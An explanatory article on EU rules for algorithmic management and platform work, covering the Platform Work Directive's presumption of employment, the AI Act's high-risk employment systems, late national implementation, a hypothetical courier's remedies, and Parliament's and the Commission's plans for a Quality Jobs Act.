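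| Person | GDPR | Platform Work Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier employed by a delivery app | Yes | All its rules | Yes, if the software is AI |
| Warehouse employee | Yes | No | Yes, if the software is AI |
| Job applicant | Yes | Only when applying to a platform, and mainly the rules on data and information | Yes, if the recruitment software is AI |
| Self-employed driver on a ride-hailing app | Yes | Rules on data, information and human decisions, but not on safety or consultation | Yes, if the software is AI |
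| *Applies from* | May 2018 | 2 December 2026, through national law | February 2025 for banned practices, 2 December 2027 for most high-risk duties |

The AI Act protects job applicants and self-employed drivers because its list of high-risk systems covers recruitment and all "work-related relationships", whatever the contract is called. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people, whether or not they are employees, when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

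### The presumption of employment

A self-employed driver can gain the directive's remaining protections, along with a minimum wage and paid leave, by showing that the job is really employment. Article 5 makes this easier by presuming an employment relationship if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work. The platform then has to prove otherwise, which is why the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls the presumption "rebuttable".

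A driver might show that the app sets the fare, tracks the route and offers less work to people who refuse rides. The platform could reply that the driver works for two competitors, sends a substitute when busy and loses nothing by refusing. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the presumption means that the platform should lose a case the driver could otherwise have lost.

The directive does not define direction and control. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed five signs of control, any two of which would have triggered the presumption, but governments could not agree on a common list. The final text leaves the definition to each country's law and practice, taking the CJEU's case law into account. The same driver could therefore count as an employee in one member state and self-employed in another.

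For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date. Countries do not have to apply it in tax, criminal or social security proceedings. Nobody becomes an employee automatically, because the driver, a representative or a public authority first has to raise the question of employment status.

About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Simet and Bacciarelli cite Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five platform workers as independent contractors and that the state loses up to €4 billion a year in taxes and contributions. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Glovo's riders were employees, and Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines.

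A platform may respond by having another company employ its couriers. Article 3 of the directive requires states to give people hired through such intermediaries the same level of protection as those hired directly. Germany's upper house of parliament, the Bundesrat, would go further in food delivery by making platforms employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour in that sector. With a ban, couriers would at least not have to work out which of two companies owes them wages.

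### Which AI systems count as high-risk

Point 4 of Annex III to the AI Act lists two groups of AI systems used in employment. The first covers AI used to recruit and select people, such as by placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The second covers AI used to make decisions affecting the terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance and behaviour.

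Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews the result;
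- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability, is always high-risk.

| Software | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that ranks applicants | Yes | It evaluates candidates and profiles them |
| AI that puts CVs into a standard layout | Probably not | Narrow procedural task |
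| AI that corrects the grammar of a finished appraisal | Probably not | Improves completed human work |
| AI that offers a job to the courier with the best acceptance record | Yes | Allocates tasks by behaviour |
| AI that offers a job to the nearest free courier | Arguably not | Position alone says little about behaviour or traits |
| Fixed rule that cuts shifts after three late deliveries | No | Probably not AI |

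Suppliers that consider a listed system exempt must document their reasoning. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market by the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Because that date has been delayed to December 2027, a private employer that installs a recruitment system earlier that year and leaves it largely unchanged could avoid those duties for years. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

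### National law after 2 December 2026

Only four member states met the deadline for the Platform Work Directive, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. Haász (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli counted three, leaving out Lithuania, in a piece published the day before the deadline.

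Haász reports that about ten of the other 23 countries had finished consulting unions and employers or had published a work plan. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. France was drafting its law, but its labour minister had said it would be late.

On the day of the deadline, Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Unions are worried about delay, and Stawiska reports that they also warn that some countries plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law, although Article 26 of the directive forbids states to use it as a reason to lower their general level of protection.

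### What a worker can do in a late country

Jonas, a hypothetical self-employed courier in Berlin, earns €450 a week through an app. On 10 December 2026 the app closes his account, and it takes him four weeks to get it back. Germany has no law implementing the directive, and he cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

His quickest option is to use the GDPR, which already applies to the platform. He can ask for his data and an explanation, and can argue that the closure was unlawful if software made the decision alone or with only a token human check.

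Jonas can also claim that he was an employee under existing German law. Spanish riders won a similar argument under Spanish law years before the directive existed. He would have to prove his status without the presumption, but since the deadline has passed, German courts must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as the national wording allows. A judge might expect the platform to produce the app's records of how it controlled his work. Costamagna and Grossio suggest that Article 31 of the Charter could make some of the directive's duties binding on platforms, but this remains untested.

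A third option is to sue the German state. In *Francovich* (C-6/90 and C-9/90, 1991), the CJEU held that people can claim compensation when a state fails to implement a directive meant to give them rights. The breach must be sufficiently serious and must have caused the loss. In *Dillenkofer* (C-178/94, 1996), the Court held that a breach is serious enough if the state has taken no measures to implement the directive by the deadline. Causation is harder to prove. Jonas lost €1,800, but he would have to show that his account would have stayed open if a human had made a proper decision, as the directive would have guaranteed. Few people would take a government to court over that sum, though a union could finance a test case for many couriers.

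He can also complain to the Commission, which can take Germany to the CJEU. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million, about 40 cents per inhabitant, for implementing the whistleblower directive late. None of the money went to whistleblowers. Spain had to pay €6.8 million for delays with a directive on work-life balance, plus €19,700 a day (about €7.2 million a year). A daily penalty seems the better incentive, because a government can still save money by acting.

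A separate treaty may eventually help platform workers. In 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first convention on decent work in the platform economy. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify it as a global minimum. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and national law would determine whether workers could rely on it in court.

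### Parliament's request for a law covering all workers

None of these protections covers warehouse employees, even in Italy or Estonia. Parliament's resolution of 17 December 2025 therefore asks the Commission to propose a law for "every worker and employer in the Union", including workers hired through intermediaries. The law would use the Platform Work Directive's definitions of automated monitoring and decision-making systems, which apply whether or not the software is AI. A pizza chain's rider and a warehouse picker would both gain protection, but genuinely self-employed people outside platforms would not.

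The resolution cannot bind employers. Only the Commission can propose such a law, and Parliament asks it to assess the law's effects first, including those on competitiveness and small firms.

Parliament wants the law to ban the processing of:

- workers' emotional, psychological or neurological states, cognitive activity and biometric data;
- private communications, including those with workers' representatives, unless a legal obligation or someone's vital interests require it;
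- data about people who are off duty or in private spaces, and live location data beyond what their tasks strictly require;
- data used to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union;
- the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as health data, and inferences about them.

The bans would also protect job applicants. They resemble those in the Platform Work Directive, but some go further, perhaps further than Parliament intended. A complete ban on biometric data would stop a laboratory from using fingerprint locks to keep untrained staff away from dangerous substances. A complete ban on health data would prevent payroll software from calculating sick pay. The GDPR contains exceptions for cases like sick pay, and a workable law would need to keep some of them.

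Parliament also lists decisions that a person must always take and that must be open to human review:

- starting or ending an employment relationship;
- renewing a contract or letting it expire;
- any change in pay;
- disciplinary action.

This list is much longer than the directive's, which centres on suspending or closing accounts. The staff time needed to apply it would vary greatly with the type of decision. A company with 600 staff might dismiss ten people a year, so having a person consider each case carefully would take little time. But if 4,000 people apply for one post and a recruiter spends three minutes on each application, the review takes 200 hours. The company could still use software to rank the applications and choose which to read first, but not to reject any without human review.

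The rule on pay is the least clear. If 500 warehouse workers receive a weekly bonus based on the number of parcels they pack, their pay changes 26,000 times a year. Spending five minutes checking each change would take more than one full-time job and would mostly repeat arithmetic. Requiring a person to approve each change to the formula would take less time and would probably protect workers better, because the formula sets how much they earn per parcel. The treaties' limits on EU action over pay should not prevent such a rule, because it governs who decides pay rather than how much people earn, although an employer could use the 2025 minimum wage ruling to argue otherwise.

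Parliament would let software decide task allocation, schedules and performance ratings, but workers could ask for an explanation and a review of its decisions. Workers and their representatives could also request a review of the whole system if they had good reason to suspect bias or a danger to health. New systems that directly affect pay, schedules or evaluation would automatically count as substantial changes requiring consultation. This would end many disputes over whether Directive 2002/14/EC applies. Labour inspectorates would supervise the safety of the systems and would need the staff and expertise to do so.

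### The Quality Jobs Act

According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, the Commission repeated its general commitment to respond to such requests with a legislative act, but said this depended on consulting unions and employers. It would do so through the Quality Jobs Act, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced in September 2025.

The EU treaties require the Commission to consult unions and employers twice before it proposes a law on working conditions, first on whether the EU should act and then on what the measure should contain. The unions and employers can then negotiate an agreement of their own.

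The first round of consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 29 January 2026 (European Commission, *Quality jobs for companies and workers in Europe*). Replies came from 12 trade union organisations and 22 employers' organisations. The second round ran from 20 July to 28 September (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). On algorithmic management, the Commission proposed to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. The other four areas were health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

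Those aims leave the main choices open. Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting* said at the outset that the planned act could be either one law or a package that might include non-binding measures. Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) noted that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

Mînzatu hoped that the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026, with a chapter on algorithmic management. EFBWW, the European federation of building and wood workers' unions, reported that 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters on 1 December, before the proposal was published. At that point it was therefore still unknown whether the act would contain Parliament's bans or its list of human decisions.

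A proposal would also be only a first step. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, the EU adopted it in October 2024, and governments had until December 2026 to apply it. At the same pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would start to cover the warehouse picker at the end of 2031, and later in countries that missed the deadline.

### Unions, employers and scholars

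Unions and employers disagree first about whether there should be a binding law. ETUC called one "essential" in the first consultation. According to a statement republished by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, ETUC found that the second consultation dealt with the right issues but was not ambitious enough. It objected that the Commission kept offering non-legislative measures as an option. ETUC wants rules based on the principle of "human in control", along with a right to training during working time.

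Unions also have different priorities. EFBWW and its allies in the food and transport sectors said they would judge the act on whether it sets binding limits on subcontracting and labour intermediaries. Rules on software would do little for a courier or builder who cannot establish which company in a chain is the employer, so the two demands support each other. But a proposal with strong rules on one and none on the other could divide the unions.

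According to Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, BusinessEurope argues that job quality in Europe is generally good and much higher than elsewhere, and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. BusinessEurope sees labour shortages, an ageing workforce and skills mismatches as more urgent problems.

A good average is a weak argument against rules aimed at particular practices, because conditions can still be bad in the jobs where employers use the software most intensively. Employers also object to duplicated duties. Parliament accepted part of this objection and asked for a law that avoids overlap and burdens small firms less. For example, one assessment could cover data protection, safety and AI risks. Pape notes that the Commission could also use the act to simplify existing duties and clarify how the laws fit together.

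The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to set a common minimum for every sector and technology. Employers would have to assess risks to equality, health, autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and throughout its use, and suspend harmful systems. Parliament's version is milder. It would require an employer to change or stop using a system only "if appropriate", after a review had found that a decision infringed a worker's rights. In a warehouse where a faulty target was injuring people, a duty to suspend could take effect before every injured worker had complained.

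The two scholars also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy, and suppliers to be accountable for its flaws. Parliament's recommendations impose no duties on suppliers, which matters most for small companies. A shop with 12 employees that rents a scheduling program cannot inspect its code or change its formula, and may be unable to explain a rota unless the supplier is required to help.
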